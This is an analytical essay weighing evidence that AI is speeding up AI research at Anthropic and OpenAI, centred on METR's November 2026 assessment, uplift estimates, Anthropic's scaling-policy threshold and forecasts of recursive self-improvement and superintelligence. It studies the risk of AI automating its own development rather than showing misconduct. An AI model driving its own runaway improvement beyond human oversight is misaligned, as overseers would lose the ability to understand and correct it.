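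According to OpenAI, by mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using over $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000 worth. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the top figure had reached $23,000 by November. These amounts measure effort rather than results, since a researcher who leaves four agents working all night on a hopeless idea adds as much to the total as one whose agents find something useful.

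OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. But the company had much more computing power by then, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. The drop in requests for technical help may be better evidence. Fewer researchers now ask colleagues for it on one of the main internal channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. Agents seem to have removed a delay there. OpenAI cautions that the tasks AI does worst will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the new bottlenecks.

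Success rates come closer to measuring useful work. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to estimate how long each request would take a person and whether the agent succeeded, and excludes cases where the outcome is unclear. Udinmwen reports that agents now complete, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but failed about three quarters of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

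These results are far below what test scores would suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. An extrapolation from test scores gave 26.7 hours for the best models in September, but Naam estimates about 12 minutes at work, based on OpenAI's own records. That is a 133-fold gap, and it was still 33-fold when Naam compared the same models.

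Some of this gap may come from what researchers ask agents to do. Some requests turn out to be impossible, and if 15% are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Researchers also hand over harder work as agents improve, which can hold the success rate down. But these effects would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. Naam's comparison is good evidence that a time horizon measured on tidy tasks does not describe what an agent can do reliably at a company.

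### What employees believe

The best-known evidence that self-reports can be wrong comes from a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Afterwards they believed that AI had cut their time by about 20%, but tasks had taken about 20% longer when AI was allowed.

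That result is out of date, because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that it gave an unreliable signal. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If half of all developers worked three times as fast with AI and refused to join, while the rest worked 10% faster, the trial would find a gain of only 10%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and it could not measure time properly when a developer ran several agents at once.

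The first trial shows that people can badly misjudge their own uplift, and the second shows why nobody has a good figure to use instead. Companies still have to rely on staff surveys, which are not always well designed. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of automating research. METR replied in May that the survey provided little evidence either way. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

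METR agreed with the conclusion, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. It also objected that the argument covered only full automation, even though AI could speed up research considerably before that point. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

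By October 2026 employees' estimates had become much larger. In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Developers in the 2025 trial overrated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, and correcting for the same error here would only reduce 12 to 8. But nobody knows whether the error stays the same when people supervise a dozen agents instead of working alongside one. The employees were also rating their own work, and they could run ten quick experiments without producing anything the company keeps.

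### How much research does Claude lead?

Anthropic designed its automation index to measure whether people or AI lead the work. In September 2026 the company, using its own models as raters, estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

An AI rater can be fairer than an employee who wants to impress a manager, and it can review far more work than a person could, but it can also give AI too much credit. If Claude led 10% of the work and the rater wrongly credited it with 18% of what people had led, the index would be 26%. The same error rate would have produced a figure of at least 18% in February, so a constant bias cannot explain the rise, although a change in the rater or in the records it reads could. The index's growth is more believable than its level, and Anthropic could make the level more believable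 by having people outside the company re-rate a random sample.

At 26%, the index is below the level at which AI leads most research work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. Dates projected from the two published endpoints alone depend on the curve chosen. A straight line through them passes 50% in February 2027, whereas an S-shaped curve, typical of how many technologies spread, passes it in October 2026.

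OpenAI has no equivalent figure, but it has sorted its agents' output by type of work, using a list that Epoch AI drew up. Output of every type grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs have grown much since then. High-level planning is still a tiny part of the total. Counting words understates planning, because a plan is much shorter than the code that implements it. However, OpenAI says that people still set its priorities.

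### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of these figures shows whether the models themselves are improving faster. METR investigated that question from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, data on several stages of training, the computing power used for each, its own analyses of the speedup, and forecasts for a future model. METR also interviewed staff. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but it gave METR more access than METR had expected. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves.

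Unreleased models matter because a company may use a model for months before releasing it, or may never release it. METR put released and unreleased models on the same timeline by recording when most employees got access to each one.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR also varied its assumption about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, the estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

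METR therefore considered other evidence alongside the index, and most of the team judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. Some disagreed, and the team said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising. The restriction to well-specified tasks matters because companies can train AI directly on tasks that a computer can grade. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) leaves this restriction out of its one-sentence summary.

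A single large jump could look like faster growth. Mowshowitz notes that someone who sees only the public models can argue that Anthropic's Mythos model was one big step, with the same pace before and after it. The unreleased models make that argument harder to defend, because scores kept rising quickly. Including the newest of them also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

A mixture of the two remains possible. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), an outsider redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fit the data quite well. On that reading, the lasting acceleration is real but smaller, and the jump should not count towards a forecast unless there is reason to expect another.

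Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before October 2025, which would make its later pace look more impressive. The trend line in METR's chart rises by about 29 points a year, so the earlier rate must have been about 15. Epoch AI found that the best models from all companies gained about 14 points a year on its index after September 2024. The two indices use different tests, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that Anthropic's earlier progress was much slower than that.

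### Is AI the cause?

Progress has sped up before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because people had invented reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. A doubling at Anthropic could in principle come from another human idea of this kind.

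METR confidently ruled out faster growth in Anthropic's training compute as the explanation. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but judged that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. That percentage is a subjective guess, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up and now try many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) stresses that METR cited no decisive evidence on the cause.

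Chips for experiments are a strong rival explanation. They are separate from the chips for training that METR considered. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that if AI makes researchers faster, the company has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

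(labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If AI multiplies labour by the same factor as the company multiplies research computing, labour accounts for 55% of the combined effect and the extra computing for 45%. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives about 44% as the share from AI's own work. Tadepalli also concludes that this share is below half.

An incentive to buy chips does not prove that Anthropic obtained them, and only growth above the old trend would count. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made its researchers faster, AI still caused the whole gain, part of it indirectly. Someone predicting next year's progress may not need to separate the direct and indirect effects. But self-sustaining acceleration has to continue without extra chips, so only the gain that AI produced directly is relevant to it.

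### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers far more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. Her argument has four steps:

1. A model's capability depends on training computing power multiplied by the quality of the software. Since training power has not grown faster, software must supply the whole gain. If each used to contribute half of progress, software now has to contribute three times as much as before. If software used to contribute two thirds, it has to contribute 2.5 times as much. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for doubts about the measurement and about AI's role.
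2. Software progress needs experiments as well as researchers. If both matter equally and the computing power for experiments keeps to its old trend, researchers have to speed up by the square of the gain, which gives four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The uplift must therefore keep growing just to maintain the new pace, and after several months it may need to be about ten.
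4. This agrees with the employees' own estimate of 12.

Cotra calls her result very uncertain, and the first step alone allows a wide range. METR said a true acceleration of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. If software used to supply half of progress, it would have to improve 1.6 or 5 times as fast to produce those accelerations, and squaring gives an uplift of 2.6 or 25. The first step also assumes that a point on the index always represents the same amount of progress. If Anthropic has shifted its effort towards the kinds of tasks that appear in tests, scores could rise twice as fast while general improvement in software sped up by less.

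The squaring in the second step comes from the Cobb-Douglas formula, in which the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips, σ, is exactly 1. The next table shows the uplift needed at other values of σ, assuming equal weight on both inputs and no extra computing power for experiments.

| σ | Software twice as fast | 2.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
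| 1 (Cotra) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.83 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 12 |
| 0.67 | 5.8 | 14 | 42 |
| 0.50 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

The top row uses the higher of the two estimates by Whitfill and Wu. Their lower estimate was close to zero, which would make any such speedup impossible. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* cites economic estimates that correspond to a σ from about 0.45 to 0.87. If one of those is right, Cotra's second step gives too small an uplift.

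In the bottom row, labour alone cannot double the pace of software progress. If the pace has more than doubled, then either chips are a weaker bottleneck than that row assumes or Anthropic had more of them for experiments. For software to improve 2.5 times as fast, researchers would need to be 6.3 times as fast with the old supply of research computing, but only 3.1 times as fast if the supply had doubled relative to its trend. Cotra and Tadepalli therefore disagree partly about the same missing figure, the amount of computing Anthropic had for experiments.

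Cotra's third step depends on how long the faster pace has lasted. Suppose software quality used to triple every year, each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, and software now improves 2.5 times as fast. After two months, the required uplift would have grown from 6.3 to about 11, close to her figure. After six months, it would be over 30. Either AI has driven the full speedup for only a short time, or the difficulty of finding new ideas grows more slowly than assumed here, or something besides AI labour has helped.

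The agreement with the polls therefore adds little, because other equally reasonable assumptions would have given 3 or 30. The poll also concerned people's own tasks, while Cotra's uplift covers everything a researcher does. She describes it as a bubble in which ten days pass for every day outside, so colleagues, meetings and hard decisions would all have to speed up along with the coding. Even so, if METR's doubling is real and mostly due to AI's labour, a company-wide uplift of only two is too small to explain it.

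### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures the company will take as AI improves, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic reaches this threshold if it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's automation of research is a plausible cause.

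In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

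The public sentence was probably true but misleading. If the best estimate is 1.97 and the error is symmetrical with a standard deviation of 0.3, there is a 46% chance that the true figure is above two. Anthropic believed the estimate was too high, which would lower that chance, but not nearly enough to justify the certainty that the public wording conveys. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

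METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In the securities filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it.

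Because the policy sets a threshold, someone has to decide between 1.9 and 2.1, even though the difference is small relative to the interval. The policy is fairly strict about the pace, which it compares with the fastest earlier period rather than the average. It is lenient about the cause, which only has to be plausible, so even Tadepalli's share of under half would be enough. A company could avoid this kind of argument by stating in advance which index it will use and how probable it must be that the threshold has been crossed.

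### Evidence that readers cannot see

METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in reaching them. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and marked where a conclusion depended on redacted evidence. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

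The terms of METR's work for Anthropic have varied. In September, METR (2026) assessed the research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release, under an unpaid agreement. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined a part of the August report that was not about acceleration.

| Review | What METR worked from | What Anthropic could do to the text |
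|---|---|---|
| September | Mainly Anthropic's answers and scores on 212 benchmarks, with ten working days to test the model | Review and edit it |
| October | Anthropic's internal risk report alone | Redact it or veto publication; it redacted nothing |
| November | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Redact unpublished information; it removed most of what METR found most informative |

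The October review had no redactions, but METR had also seen the least information for it, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of a company's openness. The public learned more from the November assessment than from the other two because METR had access to facts that nobody else outside the company had seen and was allowed to say when something was missing.

Readers should treat its conclusion as expert testimony. METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and according to Mowshowitz its team had not expected substantial acceleration. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of the conclusions matched his own, and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the company's research. But METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have read the same data and settled on 1.4 or 50%, and outsiders can't tell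 how likely that is.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is credible, since a list of what made training faster would help competitors. But a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could give the same reason. Naam calls the secrecy irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress, and contrasts it with OpenAI's more detailed publications. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A milder option would be to let a second evaluator read everything and publish its own number.

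### What outsiders can check

Anyone can plot the scores of released models, as dprkay did, to see whether progress in the best public models is speeding up. But these scores show any change only after a delay, and they leave out the unreleased models that shifted METR's estimate. The tests are also becoming less useful, and Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

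Revenue is easy to observe but can mislead. In May 2026, Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold yearly rate in 2026. OpenAI had been growing about three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined growth rate would rise as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, even if neither company sped up. Todd thought at the time that researchers had become more productive, but probably not by enough to accelerate progress much.

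Outsiders can't find the cause without data that only the companies have. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends tracking, among other things, how companies divide research spending between people and machines and how researchers use their time. OpenAI covered both in a November update, along with its own capabilities index. If other companies published the same series every quarter, people could compare the explanations directly.

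| Explanation for faster progress | What should follow if it is right | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI does more of the research | Progress quickens some months after each stronger model reaches employees. | Dates of employee access, with scores for all models |
| More chips for experiments | Progress follows the supply of chips, even in teams that use AI little. | Monthly research computing by team |
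| Hiring | Progress follows the number of experienced researchers. | Staff numbers by role |
| One large jump | Growth falls back to its earlier rate. | Scores for the next few models, released or not |
| A slow period beforehand | The speedup shrinks when the baseline changes. | Scores for all models since early 2024 |

The first row is the clearest test, because AI cannot speed up research before researchers have it. If progress sped up before employees had a strong model, something else must have started the speedup, which fits METR's view of late 2025.

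A company could also withdraw its best internal model for a month and see whether research slowed. The result would need careful interpretation, because staff would turn to the next-best model. OpenAI saw a similar shift in August, when it restricted experiments with its Astra model for security reasons. The number of chips assigned to training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models.

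## Which claims now in circulation meet the criteria?

In the weeks after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, people cited it in support of everything from a modest speedup to a takeover by AI within a year. Readers can judge such claims against nine criteria:

1. The forecaster names a quantity and a threshold, such as progress on an agreed set of tests reaching ten times its 2024 pace.
2. The forecaster gives a date and a probability. "Soon" fits almost any outcome.
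3. The forecaster states the level of claim, from "AI helps researchers" up to "singularity".
4. The forecaster explains how AI would reach that level and what could hold it back, such as a shortage of chips for experiments.
5. The evidence concerns the level claimed, not a lower one. A company whose AI writes most of its code may still be unable to do research without people.
6. The forecaster compares the present with an earlier period and considers other causes, such as hiring.
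7. Outsiders can check the data, or an auditor has seen them and discloses what the company withheld.
8. The forecaster has a record that others can score, and says what would change the forecast.
9. The sources are independent of one another.

The first five criteria are essential. Nobody can score a forecast that has no threshold, date or probability, and readers have little reason to believe one that has no mechanism or relevant evidence. The last four make a forecast more credible, but an unknown forecaster with secret data may still be right. Considering other causes becomes essential when someone claims that AI has already sped up research, because that is a causal claim. A description of the present still needs a threshold, though not a future date.

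### How METR's finding changed as people repeated it

METR estimated that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, and that "perhaps" 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also reports a result that most retellings leave out, which is that the acceleration was only a factor of 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later gains look too large, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

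The AP report, as carried by Scripps News, began by saying that Anthropic is developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". The number is right, but METR's estimate was about tasks with clear answers, while "developing" covers everything a company does to build a model. The date is also slightly off. METR's chart shows the faster pace starting in October 2025, so Anthropic had already reached it a year before the AP report.

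*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) shows that a short account can keep the caveats. It takes about two minutes to read and still mentions the redactions, the range from 1.1 to 2.9, the figure of 1.4 and the doubt about more complex work.

Other writers made METR sound surer than it was. In a newsletter primer, *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) writes that METR "discovered" a doubling and believes "almost all of the acceleration" comes from AI. METR had said "perhaps" 80%, which was a subjective guess. Changing 80% to "almost all" makes little difference, because if the pace has doubled, AI alone accounts for a speedup of 1.8 in one case and nearly 2 in the other. Dropping "perhaps" matters more, because it hides that the figure was a guess. Linch also calls Anthropic's emoji polls "surveys". Mowshowitz labels METR's range from 1.3 to 3 a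 "CI", or confidence interval, which makes a guess look like a statistical result. METR had said only that such values would not surprise it.

The largest errors are in a source further removed from the report, *AI Just Reached A Tipping Point* (ProtectOurFreedom, 2026). This post on the conservative forum Free Republic is the chatbot Grok's summary of the transcript of a YouTube video about the report and other news. The summary dates the start of the faster growth to October 2024, apparently a year too early. Between October 2024 and October 2026, Anthropic made progress that would have taken about three years at the old pace by METR's dates, but almost four by the summary's.

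ProtectOurFreedom then erred in the other direction, greatly understating AI's part in coding, by writing that the share of Anthropic's AI code written by AI had risen from under 1% to over 25%. Those figures are for the share of research that Claude leads. According to the summary in the same post, Claude writes more than 80% of the code.

Critics changed the finding too. Salvaggio calls the assessment "commissioned by Anthropic", which suggests that the company ordered and paid for it. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. Brinsa notes that METR also had sole control of its methods and conclusions. Salvaggio also limits the 80% to AI's help with "code development", whereas METR was estimating AI's effect on research as a whole.

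But there are good reasons to ask how independent METR was. Anthropic decided what METR could see, and midway through the work it dropped a planned check of how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR itself noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. A critic could have made the same point accurately by writing that METR depended on Anthropic's cooperation.

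### Salvaggio's case against recursion

Salvaggio's main arguments do not depend on who paid for the report. The first is that AI's progress in mathematics and coding does not show that it is also improving at the other skills it would need to improve itself. AI has improved so much in those two fields because companies can train it directly on tasks that a computer can check.

Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. The video summarised by ProtectOurFreedom treats AI research as highly verifiable, because a computer can check whether a change lowers a model's error or saves memory. Linch takes METR's finding as strong evidence that AI research is more like mathematics than like running a business. Both sides may be right about different parts of the work. A computer can check within hours whether a change speeds up training, but it can't check whether a research programme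 will matter in two years. If progress on tasks without clear answers also became twice as fast, Salvaggio's argument would be much weaker.

The second argument is that AI agents tend to converge. Because they are copies of the same model, a thousand of them may keep returning to the same few ideas, which Salvaggio compares to microphone feedback. This duplication would reduce the gain from adding AI researchers, and a modest reduction can turn acceleration into a slowdown. But it need not stop progress altogether, since some systems keep an archive of varied designs to avoid converging, and people at the companies still contribute ideas.

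Salvaggio's evidence is the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents answered the central questions of two unpublished papers. He writes that the models "failed spectacularly" at everything beyond the engineering. This is too strong, since the graders found the agents' first ideas reasonable. But the agents did fail at the step he cares about most, noticing that an approach has failed and starting again.

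Both arguments count against AI doing research without people, but much less against METR's finding, because people at Anthropic can still notice when an approach has failed.

### Marking five claims

Lifland and colleagues forecast in the AI Futures Project's November update that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Cotra writes that if acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Bauschard (2026) treats the singularity as already begun in the newsletter essay *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*. Kurzweil expects the singularity in 2045. Naam (2026) expects no sudden explosion "anytime soon" in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*. The first five rows of the table are the essential criteria.

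| Criterion | Lifland and colleagues | Cotra | Bauschard | Kurzweil | Naam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity and threshold | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Date and probability | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Level of claim | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Mechanism and bottlenecks | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Evidence at that level | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
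| Baseline and other causes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Checkable data or open audit | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Record, and what would change the forecast | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Independent sources | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |

None of the five claims meets every essential criterion. The AI Futures Project's forecast comes closest, falling short only on evidence. METR measured how fast people and AI improve models together, but the forecast is about AI that no longer needs people to do this. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to METR, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Researchers at Anthropic saw only "signs of life".

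A stricter judge would also mark the project down for its threshold. The project defines a Superhuman AI Researcher by whether a company would rather keep its AI or the best human team, and no company is likely to announce such a preference. The update's title also refers to an "intelligence explosion", which is a stronger claim than its main forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher. A more lenient judge would accept both the definition and the title, because the text defines its terms carefully.

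The project's record is unusually easy to check, and it is mixed. In August Lifland and colleagues wrote that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident", but less than three months later they made one of their largest revisions. By July AI was progressing at about 75% of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo, but the November update puts the speedup due to AI five months ahead of the scenario. Both figures can be true because the 75% is an average of many measures and the five months comes from only one. Quoting only one of them can make the scenario look too slow or too fast.

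### Cotra's "naive extrapolation"

A doubled pace of progress can lead to superintelligence within a year if the pace keeps doubling. Suppose Anthropic has made two years' worth of progress in the past 12 months, and every further two years' worth doubles the pace again. The next stage then runs at four times the old pace and takes six months, the one after takes three months, and all future stages, including these two, fit into 12 months.

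The result depends on how much progress it takes to double the pace. If each doubling needs twice as much progress as the last, every stage takes a year. The pace would be four times the old one for the first year and eight times for the second. That is extremely fast, but it gives people far more time to react. We cannot tell from one doubling which pattern will follow.

Cotra calls the extrapolation naive and makes it conditional on the acceleration compounding, so one judge might refuse to score it as a forecast. Cotra would have to give a probability that the acceleration will compound to make it one. Another judge might score it lower than the table does, because "superintelligence" has no agreed threshold and many readers will remember only "within a year".

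### Six days in November

Bauschard bases his essay on the events of a single week. An Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs, five hours apart, of a 47-year-old conjecture about computation. A Stanford physicist published a proposal on quantum gravity after months of work with GPT-6 Astra, and a historian used the same model to identify the likely artist of an anonymous sketchbook in 22 minutes.

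Bauschard considers the speed of progress the most important news. In August Anthropic had reported only a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, and three months later it had the whole proof. He argues that AI now produces new knowledge, that some of this knowledge helps build better AI, and that "singularity" always referred to this loop.

His evidence does well on two of the criteria that add weight. It is easier to check than METR's, because the mathematical proofs are public, and it comes from several companies and many separate problems. It shows that AI can make major discoveries in fields where people can verify the answer. But it does not support the claim in his title, because it does not show that these discoveries speed up AI research, let alone that human history is breaking off.

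His most promising link between mathematics and better AI is matrix multiplication, the basic operation of modern AI. In theory, the number of steps it takes grows as a power of the matrix size, and in October OpenAI released a proof that lowers the exponent from about 2.37 to 2.25. If nothing else changed, multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns would take about a third as many steps. But the algorithms behind earlier records for this exponent save time only on matrices far too large for any real computer, so AI companies do not use them. The 1% that Google's AlphaEvolve saved in training Gemini is better evidence of a self-improvement loop.

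Bauschard is right that the singularity has begun by his own definition, in which AI's discoveries help to build better AI. A judge could also give him some credit under Vinge's definition, in which a singularity makes the future hard to foresee, because most AI researchers had expected a result like this to take decades. But forecasts of employment and GDP have held up, so forecasts have so far failed only in certain fields.

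### Kurzweil's 2045

Kurzweil's 2045 date has a clearer threshold than its reputation suggests. In *The Singularity Is Near* he wrote that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of the book, measuring both in calculations per second. He estimated that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy as much computation as all human brains perform together, and that people would be spending a trillion dollars a year, or a billion times $1,000, on computation.

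In 2045, someone can check whether the computing hardware Kurzweil predicted exists. But calculations per second measure only hardware, and a billionfold increase need not make machines a billion times as intelligent or transform human life. His evidence that computation has become cheaper is public and goes back many decades, though it does little to show whether AI will improve itself. He gave no probability for the date, so we will not know how to score his forecast if 2045 turns out to be a little early or late.

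Ray Kurzweil graded his own predictions much more generously than outside volunteers did, so judgments of his record differ. He has kept 2045 as his date for the singularity for more than twenty years. Researchers have learned a great deal in that time about how AI improves, and a forecaster who uses new evidence would normally change the date at least a little.

### Naam's case for a weak loop

Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, published his essay on September 27, six weeks before METR's assessment. He accepts that AI helps to improve itself and expects its progress to be faster than that of nearly any other technology. His question is whether even fully autonomous self-improvement would run away. The argument goes as follows:

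1. AI is already superhuman in some narrow fields, so narrow feats alone do not show that an explosion is near.
2. Real AI research is harder than tests and forecasts suggest. Naam's comparison with OpenAI's records, for example, put the tasks that agents complete reliably at about 12 minutes.
3. Impressive figures about AI's output bring sharply diminishing returns in actual progress.
4. There are no signs of a runaway acceleration so far.
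5. Ideas get harder to find, so keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. Companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.
6. On the best current data, the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away".

The fourth step, the claim that nothing has sped up, has held up worst, because METR's data on unreleased models make it much harder to maintain. There was already a hint of acceleration at the time, since Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, from about the same week, estimated a speedup of at least 1.5. But a doubling is not a runaway, so Naam could give up this claim and keep the rest.

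The fifth step is right that ideas get harder to find, but that does not settle whether progress will accelerate. Returns to research can still stay high enough for acceleration, as they did in chip research.

We can measure the loop's strength by how much further progress each unit of progress causes, as physicists do with neutrons in a reactor. At a strength of 1, the loop just sustains itself. If today's loop is 5 to 10 times too weak for that, as Naam says, its strength is 0.1 to 0.2. At 0.2, each unit of progress by people leads to another 0.2 units, then 0.04 and so on, for a total of 1.25. Over the whole range, AI progress would be between 11% and 25% faster than without the loop.

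METR's findings suggest a stronger loop. Lifland and colleagues infer from them that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would require a loop strength of about 0.41. The loop would have to become about 2.4 times stronger to sustain itself. But METR would not have been surprised by a true factor of only 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, the strength would be 0.19, which is inside Naam's range. This calculation is crude because it assumes that every gain feeds back at once and ignores any extra chips. Still, it shows that METR's uncertainty is wide enough to include both the AI Futures Project's view and Naam's.

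Cunningham and colleagues' figures, which are based on estimates by Anthropic staff, imply a smaller shortfall than Naam's. By their figures, the loop needed to be less than twice as strong. The staff estimates were probably too high, and correcting them would make the shortfall larger and closer to Naam's.

Even if Naam is right about today's loop, he needs an estimate of how fast it is strengthening to support "anytime soon." A fivefold to tenfold increase would take 2.3 to 3.3 years if the loop's strength doubles every year, or 14 to 20 months if it doubles every six months. Naam's essay would be easier to score if he gave, say, a 90% chance that Anthropic's models will improve no faster in 2028 than in 2026.

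To his credit, Naam writes that he could be wrong, notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and calls for better data. A judge could still fairly ask which data would change his mind. The introduction to his essay, on the economics blog Noahpinion, credits him with foreseeing the fall in the cost of solar power and batteries, which is a good record but in a different field. The introduction takes no position on his conclusion and predicts that the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" with or without an explosion.

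### Do the forecasts agree because they share a source?

The summary posted by ProtectOurFreedom describes "a quiet, simultaneous update by previously skeptical people". That is weaker support than it sounds, because people who read the same report in the same week tend to change their minds at the same time.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) presents new predictions by the AI Futures Project, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano and others as part of the response to METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues call the assessment the biggest source for their revision. Cotra also builds on it, and thanks two of the AI Futures forecasters for comments. Linch cites METR, Cotra and the AI Futures Project, so a reader may count four sources where there is one set of measurements. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report isn't an independent check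 either, because METR based the review on the same access.

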